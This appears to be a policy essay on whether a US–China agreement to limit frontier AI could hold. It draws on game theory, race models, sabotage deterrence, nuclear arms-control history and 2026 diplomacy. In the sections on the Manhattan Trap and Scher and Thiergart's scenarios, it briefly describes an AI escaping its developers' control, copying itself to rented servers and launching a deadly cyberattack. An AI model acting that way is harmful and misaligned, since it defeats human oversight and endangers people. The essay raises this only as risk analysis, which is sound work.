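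3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*(1 + 9*q*)/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to

*d* ≥ 2/(4 − 9*q*).

To sustain compliance, *d* must be at least about 0.65 when *q* is 0.1, and about 0.91 when *q* is 0.2. When *q* is 2/9 (about 0.22), *d* must be 1, meaning that the government cares about the distant future as much as about today. Above that, no degree of patience is enough. Patience even makes compliance less attractive, because a patient government gives more weight to later periods, which on average now favour the cheat.

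The threshold also depends on how much winning is worth. If winning were worth 50 a period, the threshold would fall from 22% to about 4%, so a government could have reason to cheat even if it thought its attempt would almost certainly fail.

One government that believes it could gain a decisive advantage is enough to undermine an agreement. If Beijing thinks such an advantage is impossible but Washington thinks it has a 30% chance of gaining one, Washington will want to cheat. If Beijing knows this, it has no reason to comply either.

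### Promises that a stronger state can't make

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states fight when war is so costly that both sides should prefer some peaceful settlement. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't credibly promise not to use that power later.

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 a period, or 10 in total if *d* is 0.9. One of them has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from the next period on. A war now is worth 7 to it, minus its losses from fighting. If it waits, its rival can offer it the whole 1 today. After the shift, the rival has no reason to leave it much more than it could then get by war, which is about 1 in total. Waiting is therefore worth about 1.9, so the declining state attacks unless its losses from fighting would exceed 5.1, over half of everything at stake. The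 rival would willingly promise it a larger share later, but nobody could enforce that promise.

Slow shifts are much less dangerous. If the declining state's chance fell only to 65%, waiting would be worth about 6.85, and almost any loss from war would be enough to keep the peace.

If the United States were close to a decisive lead, China would be the declining state. Washington could promise never to use its AI against the Chinese government, but Beijing would have no way to enforce the promise once Washington had that lead. If Chinese chips were about to catch up instead, the United States would be tempted to use its lead while it lasted. Since nobody can measure the trend well, both governments could fear decline at the same time.

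### The number of racers and what they know

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the care that team took. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

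The model also has a term for enmity, *e*. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival building one is as bad as a disaster. A government that expects the winner to take everything has an *e* close to 1.

If two teams know each other's skill, a leader ahead by Δ can set its safety level no higher than Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Above that level, the follower would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five.

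With full enmity and skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's skill, including its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every team's skill | 67% | 83% |

More teams generally mean more danger because the leader's margin shrinks, which favours keeping the number of holders at two. Lower enmity helps about as much. Halving enmity between two fully informed teams reduces the risk from 67% to 42%.

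In the race model, a team that knows a rival is close behind takes less care. This is a weaker argument against monitoring than it first appears, because inspectors would mainly check whether chips are training a forbidden AI system, which reveals less about a team's skill. The race model also gives the teams no way to agree to stop, so it describes what the two holders would go back to if their agreement failed.

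### What the two governments say they expect

President Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins. Remember that." SI is his abbreviation for "super intelligence", the name he prefers for AI. The quotation comes from *Trump Has a Nasty Surprise for Big Tech* (2026) on RedState, a partisan site, but Czech public television's ČT24 also reports it in *Trump chce udržet datová centra v USA, firmám hrozí obřími daněmi*.

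Trump had been saying this for months. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that he used nearly the same words before the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, and complained that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. At the end of September he said the race would have only a winner and a loser, and doubted that anyone could come second, according to MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). By November he was putting China second and saying there was no third place, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

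Trump may not mean a decisive strategic advantage. In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Britain led the Industrial Revolution, but other countries still industrialised, so he may be thinking of wealth and prestige. At the November news conference he also said the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them.

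His comments after talking to Xi in September are more discouraging. According to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*, he said that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that a leader doesn't open itself up to its rival. A government can hold that view just because it expects to stay ahead, even if it doesn't believe in a decisive advantage.

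The heads of American AI companies come closer to describing a runaway lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman called the help researchers were already getting from AI a "larval version" of AI improving itself. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and called for slower development. Altman endorsed the call, and Yeni Şafak lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk as also supporting more controlled development.

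Chinese officials talk less about winning and more about using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 China's State Council published its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which set targets of over 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In July 2026 Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

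If Chinese leaders believe the benefits come mainly from adoption, their *q* is low and an agreement is easier for them to keep. But a country that is behind has good reason to say being first doesn't matter. If Trump's account of the September talks is right, Xi did care about the American lead. Public speeches are weak evidence of what either government would do if it thought it could gain a decisive advantage.

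### Is either side running away?

American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, and so far that lead hasn't clearly grown. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was 5 points in May 2025, about 9 in December and about 7 in April 2026, with margins of error of several points. Distillation, smuggled chips and published weights all help China keep up.

But the index covers only released models, and a company could have a much better one in private. The past gap is also a weak guide to what would happen once AI did most of the research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that fully automating AI research would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

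Suppose the United States automated AI research first and then progressed at three times the normal speed. If China reached the same point seven months later, the United States would by then be 21 months of normal progress ahead, three times the lead that a seven-month lag would normally give it. China would probably speed up less after that than the United States did, since it has far fewer chips for experiments, although a shortage of chips would slow the United States too.

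The United States does lead China in computing power, but some of the evidence for an overwhelming lead is poor. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Trump's claim in November that the United States was "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking". China was making chips on a 7-nanometre process by 2022 or 2023, about five years after the Taiwanese company TSMC. RedState compares 376 Chinese data centres that support AI with roughly 5,000 American data centres of all kinds. Most data centres have little to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of their power use in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart.

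Even a large lead in AI might not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't dominate the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because it chose not to use them. An AI that could find and disable a rival's missiles could make such a lead decisive, but there is no public evidence that one exists.

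A decisive advantage therefore looks unlikely in the near term, but nobody can rule it out, and even a small chance of one could undermine an agreement. In the illustration, a government that valued the prize highly enough would cheat for a one-in-twenty chance of winning it, and the evidence is far too weak to persuade a worried government that the chance is lower than that.

### A race that nobody wins

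In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence might give its first developer a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes a race self-defeating. A system powerful enough to defeat every rival would be powerful enough to escape its developers' control, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that. Rivals might go to war to stop its development. If the United States did win, whoever controlled the system could use it to undermine American democracy.

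In the game, fear of losing control of AI might deter a government from cheating. Suppose a government has an even chance of winning, so that it would certainly cheat in the earlier illustration. If it values losing control of its AI after winning at −10 per period, cheating stops being attractive to a patient government once the chance that a winner loses control is above 25%.

This holds only if each side expects the other to comply. A government that thinks its rival will build the system anyway can't avoid the danger by abstaining, and may prefer to take the risk itself. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too. A trust dilemma offers more hope than a prisoner's dilemma because good monitoring could solve it.

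The argument's weak point is that leaders have to believe it. Many who accept the danger in principle probably also believe that their own side would be more careful than the other. A disaster might change their minds. In one hypothetical future in Scher and Thiergart's survey, the United States and China agree to restrict training after an AI escapes, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. This is plausible, but it depends on a disaster that frightens both governments without being too large to survive.

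### Sabotage before the finish

Another reply is to punish a state before it can win. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start by covertly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. No state would make the bid, because each would expect this response.

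Hendrycks and his colleagues think the major powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate. Their proposal combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states.

In the game, sabotage makes a bid less likely to succeed. A government with a *q* of 0.3 won't comply, however patient it is. If the threat of sabotage halves *q* to 0.15, the government will comply if *d* is at least about 0.75. Retaliation can also make failure worse. If a failed bid led to a conflict worth −5 a period instead of 1, the *q* above which even a very patient government won't comply would rise from 22% to 53%.

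Critics doubt that the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't reliably see how close a project is to superintelligence, because chips, power and buildings are poor guides to capability, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) points out that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas an AI project has no obvious moment when it becomes a bid for dominance. It's also uncertain how much an attack would delay a project.

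Scher and Thiergart's figures support the critics. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. A state could probably hide several such clusters and train one model across them. A saboteur would have to find most of the clusters, and the developer could restart training from a saved copy of the model.

The location of data centres also matters. Trump threatened in November to tax American companies that build them abroad, arguing that China would otherwise take them. If the data centres stayed in the United States, China could bomb them only by attacking American territory, which would make the last step of the ladder less credible and far more dangerous.

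These objections are serious, but they apply less to a state that is letting inspectors in. Sabotage looks more useful as a backstop to an agreement than as a substitute for one. Inspectors would make it easier to detect a bid early, and the threat of sabotage would give each side a response short of leaving the agreement.

### A leader that lets itself be watched

Another of Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical futures resembles Fearon's problem of shifting power, but ends peacefully. An American company, working with the government, develops an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. Fearing that the system will rapidly improve itself, China threatens war. To avoid war, the two sides agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Because China has so little compute, there is much less to monitor on its side. China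 might also get access to the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart call their futures plausible but not their main predictions, and they set this one in early 2026, which passed without any such agreement. The scenario's logic is still useful. The United States can't credibly promise to be generous after gaining a decisive advantage, but it can let China check that it isn't gaining one. Unusually, the stronger state would face most of the restrictions, and most of the inspectors would be Chinese. Washington would accept these terms only if it believed the threat of war and thought war would be worse than giving up its lead.

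It would also be a bad time to start inspecting. The most dangerous attacker on a data centre that the survey considers is a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that once AI is as good as human experts, the equivalent might be 100,000 AIs, and tools designed for today's threats would probably fail. In the game, cheating would then stay hidden for longer just as the prize came within reach.

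## Would China accept limits while it is behind?

An agreement that limits both holders needs the consent of the one that is behind. The best evidence on whether China would consent comes from nuclear arms control, where it is far behind the United States and Russia. China has consistently refused to negotiate limits with them, though it has sometimes been willing to talk about reducing the risk of war.

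### Empty chairs in Vienna

New START, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. In 2019 the Trump administration began insisting that any future deal include China. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, complained that China remained outside arms control and could "build up to an unlimited level". Trump said China would very much like to take part. The Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* records that the Chinese foreign ministry ruled this out in July.

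China had set out its reasons in a 2010 white paper, where it said that the countries with the largest arsenals had to make drastic, binding and verifiable cuts before other nuclear states could join the negotiations. In 2019, China had around 290 warheads, while the United States had about 6,185 and Russia about 6,490.

On 8 June 2020 the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, invited China to join his arms control talks with Russia in Vienna, and China declined the next day. *No Progress Toward Extending New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) describes how he still put Chinese flags in front of empty seats and tweeted a photograph. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, wished the United States and Russia luck with extending New START and wondered "how LOW you can go".

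Fu said on 8 July that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States were ready to come down to China's level, but that he knew this wouldn't happen. The State Department replied that it welcomed China's commitment to negotiate. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*, a Chinese spokesman answered with an idiom about "a bright person who plays dumb". Nobody tested Fu's offer, so it's hard to know whether he meant it. The Guardian Nigeria also quotes him as asking for a "comparable" level, a stricter condition than the drastic cuts of the 2010 white paper.

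Fu did offer to discuss nuclear risks among all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and China held arms-control talks with the United States alone in November 2023, but it called off the next round in July 2024. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quotes the foreign ministry's explanation that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere". Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, suspects that China had other reasons too, since earlier talks between the two countries' experts had been disappointing. If he is right, ending the arms sales wouldn't have been enough to bring China back.

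### From New START to Shenzhen

In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. In it, China repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks the white paper may disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, though he thinks such openness was never likely.

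New START expired in February 2026, leaving the largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in half a century (Zhang 2026, *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*). Trump wanted a replacement that included China. In October, Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said it would be neither fair nor reasonable to involve China in disarmament talks.

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and doesn't mention AI. The first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set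 no date and announced no talks on limiting their own arsenals.

At the meeting Xi called for all nuclear weapons to be banned and destroyed, much as China had in 1963. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) adds that, instead of three-way disarmament talks, China proposes a pact among the nuclear powers not to use the weapons first. Neither proposal would limit the size of China's arsenal unless the United States and Russia gave up theirs.

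The declaration is still a small change, because China had previously wanted to discuss nuclear risks among five powers rather than three. China also agreed to discuss keeping nuclear weapons from other countries without agreeing to discuss limits on its own weapons. An AI agreement in which only third states stop would require roughly the same of China.

### Ratios, freezes and ceilings

The numbers make China's reluctance easy to understand. The table shows what different rules would allow, using the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2026, as reported in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*.

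| Rule | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, January 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Everyone cuts by half | 2,521 | 2,710 | 310 |
| Everyone freezes | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Equal ceiling of 620 | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 620, with room to grow |

Equal percentage cuts would keep the American arsenal about eight times the size of China's, though they sound fair. They could also leave China worse off, since a force of 310 warheads is less likely to survive a surprise attack than one of 620.

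A freeze would also preserve the ratio of US to Chinese warheads, and it would mainly constrain China, whose arsenal is growing fastest. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, so a freeze now would leave it with at least 380 fewer than that. Refusing limits has already helped China, because a freeze in 2019 would have fixed the ratio at about 21 US warheads for every Chinese one, instead of today's lower ratio.

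If both countries were capped at China's level, the United States would have to scrap 88% of its warheads and China none. A higher cap would let China expand its arsenal. Thomas Countryman, a former American official who chaired the Arms Control Association's board, told Congress in 2019 that applying New START's limits to China meant either "giving our blessing to a fivefold increase" in its stockpile or cutting to its level. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, made the same objection in 2020.

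The gap also depends on what negotiators count. According to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*, the United States and Russia each keep about 1,780 warheads ready for use, less than three times China's total, and the rest in storage. Under New START's counting rules, however, China would have been counted as having only about 20 warheads in 2019, because it was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles. The Chinese scholar Li Bin said China should consider joining a treaty that counted whole arsenals.

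Some proposals could make limits easier for the weaker side to accept. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, has suggested that China freeze its arsenal as long as the other two keep reducing theirs. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out that China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* therefore suggests that a voluntary promise by all three to observe that limit could be acceptable to Beijing. The promise would give China formal equality but wouldn't restrain it much.

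### The American case

The United States has a reasonable complaint too. It would have to deter two large nuclear powers with a force designed mainly for one if it and Russia accepted limits while China kept building. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) reports that the White House made this case for including China, citing how fast its stockpile was growing. The argument is stronger than it was in 2019, when China had less than half as many warheads.

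American policy in the first round wasn't very convincing, though. By mid-2020 the administration had made no concrete proposal and named no concessions. Countryman suspected that the demand was a "poison pill" meant to kill New START. Billingslea assured a senator that the United States would not accept limits on its missile defences in talks with Russia, even though China had named missile defence as an obstacle to disarmament.

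Experts disagree about what would persuade China to negotiate. The Hindustan Times article argues that China won't negotiate until it reaches nuclear parity with the United States, which might happen around 2035, and that it wants a force able to deter the United States from fighting over Taiwan. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, thinks China can't reach parity. He attributes the growth of its arsenal mainly to fear that American missiles and missile defences could leave China unable to strike back, so the arsenal's eventual size will depend heavily on what the United States builds.

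China has stopped well short of parity before, which supports Zhang. In the 1980s it judged its force large enough once it could hit back at Soviet cities, then stopped building warheads and producing material for them. But its main adversary is now the United States, which is planning missile interceptors in space, and China's uranium enrichment has reportedly grown by half since the start of 2025. Even if Zhang is right, China doesn't seem close to stopping.

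### The same limits in AI

By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. That is close to the nuclear ratio, so the same rules would have similar effects. If both countries halved their compute, the ratio would stay the same, but China might no longer have enough both to train frontier models and to serve its users.

A freeze that held each side to the best model it already had would make China's lag permanent. At present, a Chinese company can expect to match the best American model in about seven months. A common cap at the American level would be much better for China, which could catch up and then stay equal.

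Equal compute ceilings would require the United States to give up more than China. If it had to reduce its compute to China's total, it would lose about 86%. A limit on single training runs could be just as uneven. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have forbidden GPT-4 in 2023 but allowed the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in 2026. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would restrict both countries but leave American developers with more unused compute.

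Openness is harder for China to accept. Billingslea demanded an end to the "Great Wall of Secrecy" around China's nuclear build-up. But a small force is safer if the enemy doesn't know where all of it is. In AI, inspectors could learn how many of China's chips were smuggled, how well Huawei's chips work in practice, and how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Washington could use each of these to tighten its restrictions.

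China accepts some openness. It told the United States and others in advance about missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although it refuses to make such notice a formal duty. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models. Beijing might find it easier to let outsiders test its models than to let them count its chips.

### Where the comparison breaks down

China's nuclear arsenal was small partly by choice. Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that it "should not be large", and Mao told the Soviet ambassador a year later that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. A government that only wants to be able to retaliate can be far behind in numbers and still feel fairly safe.

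AI has no obvious equivalent of having enough bombs, and China is trying to close the gap with the United States. China would therefore find an AI freeze harder to accept than it would have found a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. But being behind could be more dangerous in AI if the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, so China would have more reason to want limits that slow the United States down.

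The trends in nuclear weapons and AI also differ. China's warhead count is rising relative to the American one, so China can expect better terms if it waits. In AI, the American lead in compute seems to be growing. If Chinese leaders expect that to continue, they should prefer a deal now to one in 2028. But they may not expect it, because Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite the chip shortage.

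China joined talks with the United States on AI risk in 2026, but this doesn't mean it would accept limits. China also held nuclear talks in 2023 and promised more in Shenzhen, but it hasn't accepted a limit on its warheads.

China would probably refuse an AI freeze or an equal percentage cut. It might accept a ceiling near its own level, especially if checking compliance didn't expose its chip supply. Such a ceiling would be the AI equivalent of Fu's 2020 offer, and would require the United States to give up more than China.

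## Would the United States accept China as an equal holder?

The United States could accept China's position in AI to three degrees. The least demanding is dialogue, in which American officials discuss shared dangers with their Chinese counterparts but concede nothing about China's position. The second is tacit recognition, in which Washington treats China as the only other country whose consent matters, without signing anything to that effect. The third is formal status, in which an agreement would state China's position, as the NPT does for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

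A full nonproliferation-style agreement would have to formally name its holders, because abstaining states would need to know whom they were exempting. But it could name China as a holder and still allow the United States more compute, so formal status wouldn't make the two equal.

### How the Soviet Union became an equal

The United States acknowledged in writing that the Soviet Union was its equal in May 1972, almost 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country the same number of defensive missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The two leaders also signed a statement on their relations that referred to "the principle of equality". Brezhnev seems to have valued this statement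 more than the Americans did.

The freeze favoured the Soviet Union, which could have about 2,350 launchers to the United States' 1,710. Nixon's officials accepted this because the United States had roughly twice as many warheads and led in bombers, which the agreement did not cover. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, expected the Soviet Union to catch up in warheads and keep its lead in launchers. His amendment to the resolution approving the agreement asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

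The amendment only "urged and requested" this, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so later presidents treated the request as a condition. In 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a combined ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each country.

Equality was easier to defend in the Senate because American hawks had asked for it. Equality in AI would be an American concession, since the United States is ahead. A treaty that capped both countries at China's present compute would satisfy Jackson's wording, even though the United States would have to give up most of its own compute. Senators who want to preserve the lead would need a stricter rule than Jackson's.

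By 1972 Washington had also stopped trying to prevent Soviet parity. The Soviet Union could destroy the United States even after an American first strike, and more American missiles wouldn't have changed that. American officials don't think Chinese parity in AI is inevitable, or they wouldn't be restricting China's access to chips.

Even so, many Americans disliked treating Moscow as an equal. In 1976 Ford stopped using the word "détente" while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination. The Senate never voted on SALT II, the 1979 treaty with equal ceilings, though both governments largely observed its limits until 1986.

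### Two Chinese phrases

At a summit in California in June 2013, Xi proposed a "new type of great power relations" to President Obama, based on avoiding conflict, mutual respect and cooperation that benefits both. Obama's officials were receptive at first, and that November his national security adviser, Susan Rice, said Washington wanted to put such a model into practice. The administration later dropped the phrase, partly because Beijing took "mutual respect" to cover its claim to Taiwan and partly because the phrase made Asian allies uneasy.

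In 2026 Washington accepted a similar phrase. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said they had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". American and Soviet negotiators used "strategic stability" to describe a nuclear balance in which neither side gains by striking first, so the new phrase arguably suggests equality more strongly than the old one.

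*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's emphasis on this framework as a way to extend the trade truce and buy China time. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that strategic competition is unchanged and that further meetings will only manage tensions. If both are right, the phrase was useful to Xi and required Trump to give up little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks, spoke in November of a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". The sentence quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not mention strategic stability.

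### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The AI talks began with alarm about an American model, Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and shared it only with selected organisations so that they could protect their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point for restarting talks. Anthropic expanded access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

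After the May summit, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting such models. China's foreign ministry mentioned only an "intergovernmental dialogue". The protocol Bessent described was probably the closest either government came in 2026 to joint action against proliferation, though it concerned terrorists and criminals rather than other states.

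The two governments planned the first AI talks of Trump's presidency for September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

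Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that for the incident channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

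On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. He added that the dialogue would show how two nations could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership".

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same sentence he said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This second rule is much narrower, because it would still let an army use AI to choose minor targets without human involvement.

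The understanding rests mainly on Bessent's account. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included it. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. This fits Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the rule would work. In wartime, an officer who approved whatever the machine recommended might satisfy the rule.

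Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more, but it's harder to say what would violate it. Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with the AI race, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

### How much recognition was that?

At the APEC summit, Trump rejected AI rules made by many countries together, saying the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control, but the two leaders were closer than the headline suggests. Back in Washington, Trump announced joint guardrails that were to come from "the two of us", as quoted by KJZZ. He also told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes",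 according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article in the partisan Epoch Times.

A president who refuses global rules but wants to write some with one rival tacitly recognizes that rival. The United States took a similar approach to the G20, the group of large economies it chairs in 2026. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that American officials were cutting the agenda and saw the December summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

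That summit falls on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). In early December, the German investor article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) listed AI regulation among the planned topics, along with trade and Taiwan, but named tariffs as the possible result. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, but the leaders face no similar deadline on AI.

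The evidence goes beyond dialogue, but it shows that the United States recognises China as its main rival, not as an equal. Trump ranks China second, and Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American developers to stay at the frontier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip restrictions again. So far nothing published gives China formal status as an equal, and a guardrail that bound both countries to the same limits would be the first real sign of that status.

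The recognition also seems to depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### The American argument over China's place

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the US–China relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

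McGuire does not oppose an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting the talks to put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. China would be an unequal party to such a deal, and the previous section gives little reason to think China would sign.

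In a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander expect less and think Washington should ask for less. They want experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and contain dangerous ones. Neither side would do anything in exchange for the other's restraint. They cite the 2024 nuclear statement as a model because neither country made its policy depend on the other's promise. The talks would not cover export controls, Chinese access to American models or China's publication of model weights.

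Parallel measures avoid the question of China's status altogether. There is also a practical reason to keep to technical matters. At AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. But parallel measures include only what each government would do anyway. Keeping frontier AI from third states would require China to restrain companies that profit from publishing their models, and it's hard to see why Beijing would do that without something in return.

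*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for going further. Research on controlling AI needs time, which the two countries could gain by slowing development together. It argues that they wouldn't have to trust each other, because the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an uncontrolled system could threaten that even if an American developer built it. Its proposals include an emergency line, a shared definition of a serious threat, a working group, open publication of research on AI control and a joint presidential statement. The September summit produced something like the emergency line and a continuing dialogue.

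Chinese state television had set two conditions for the September talks. Washington had to separate real security threats from technological competition and show that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition, citing investigations of OpenAI by several states and restrictions on American models. That assessment is too generous, because the federal framework for testing models is secret and the state law the Center cites for independent audits doesn't require them until 2028.

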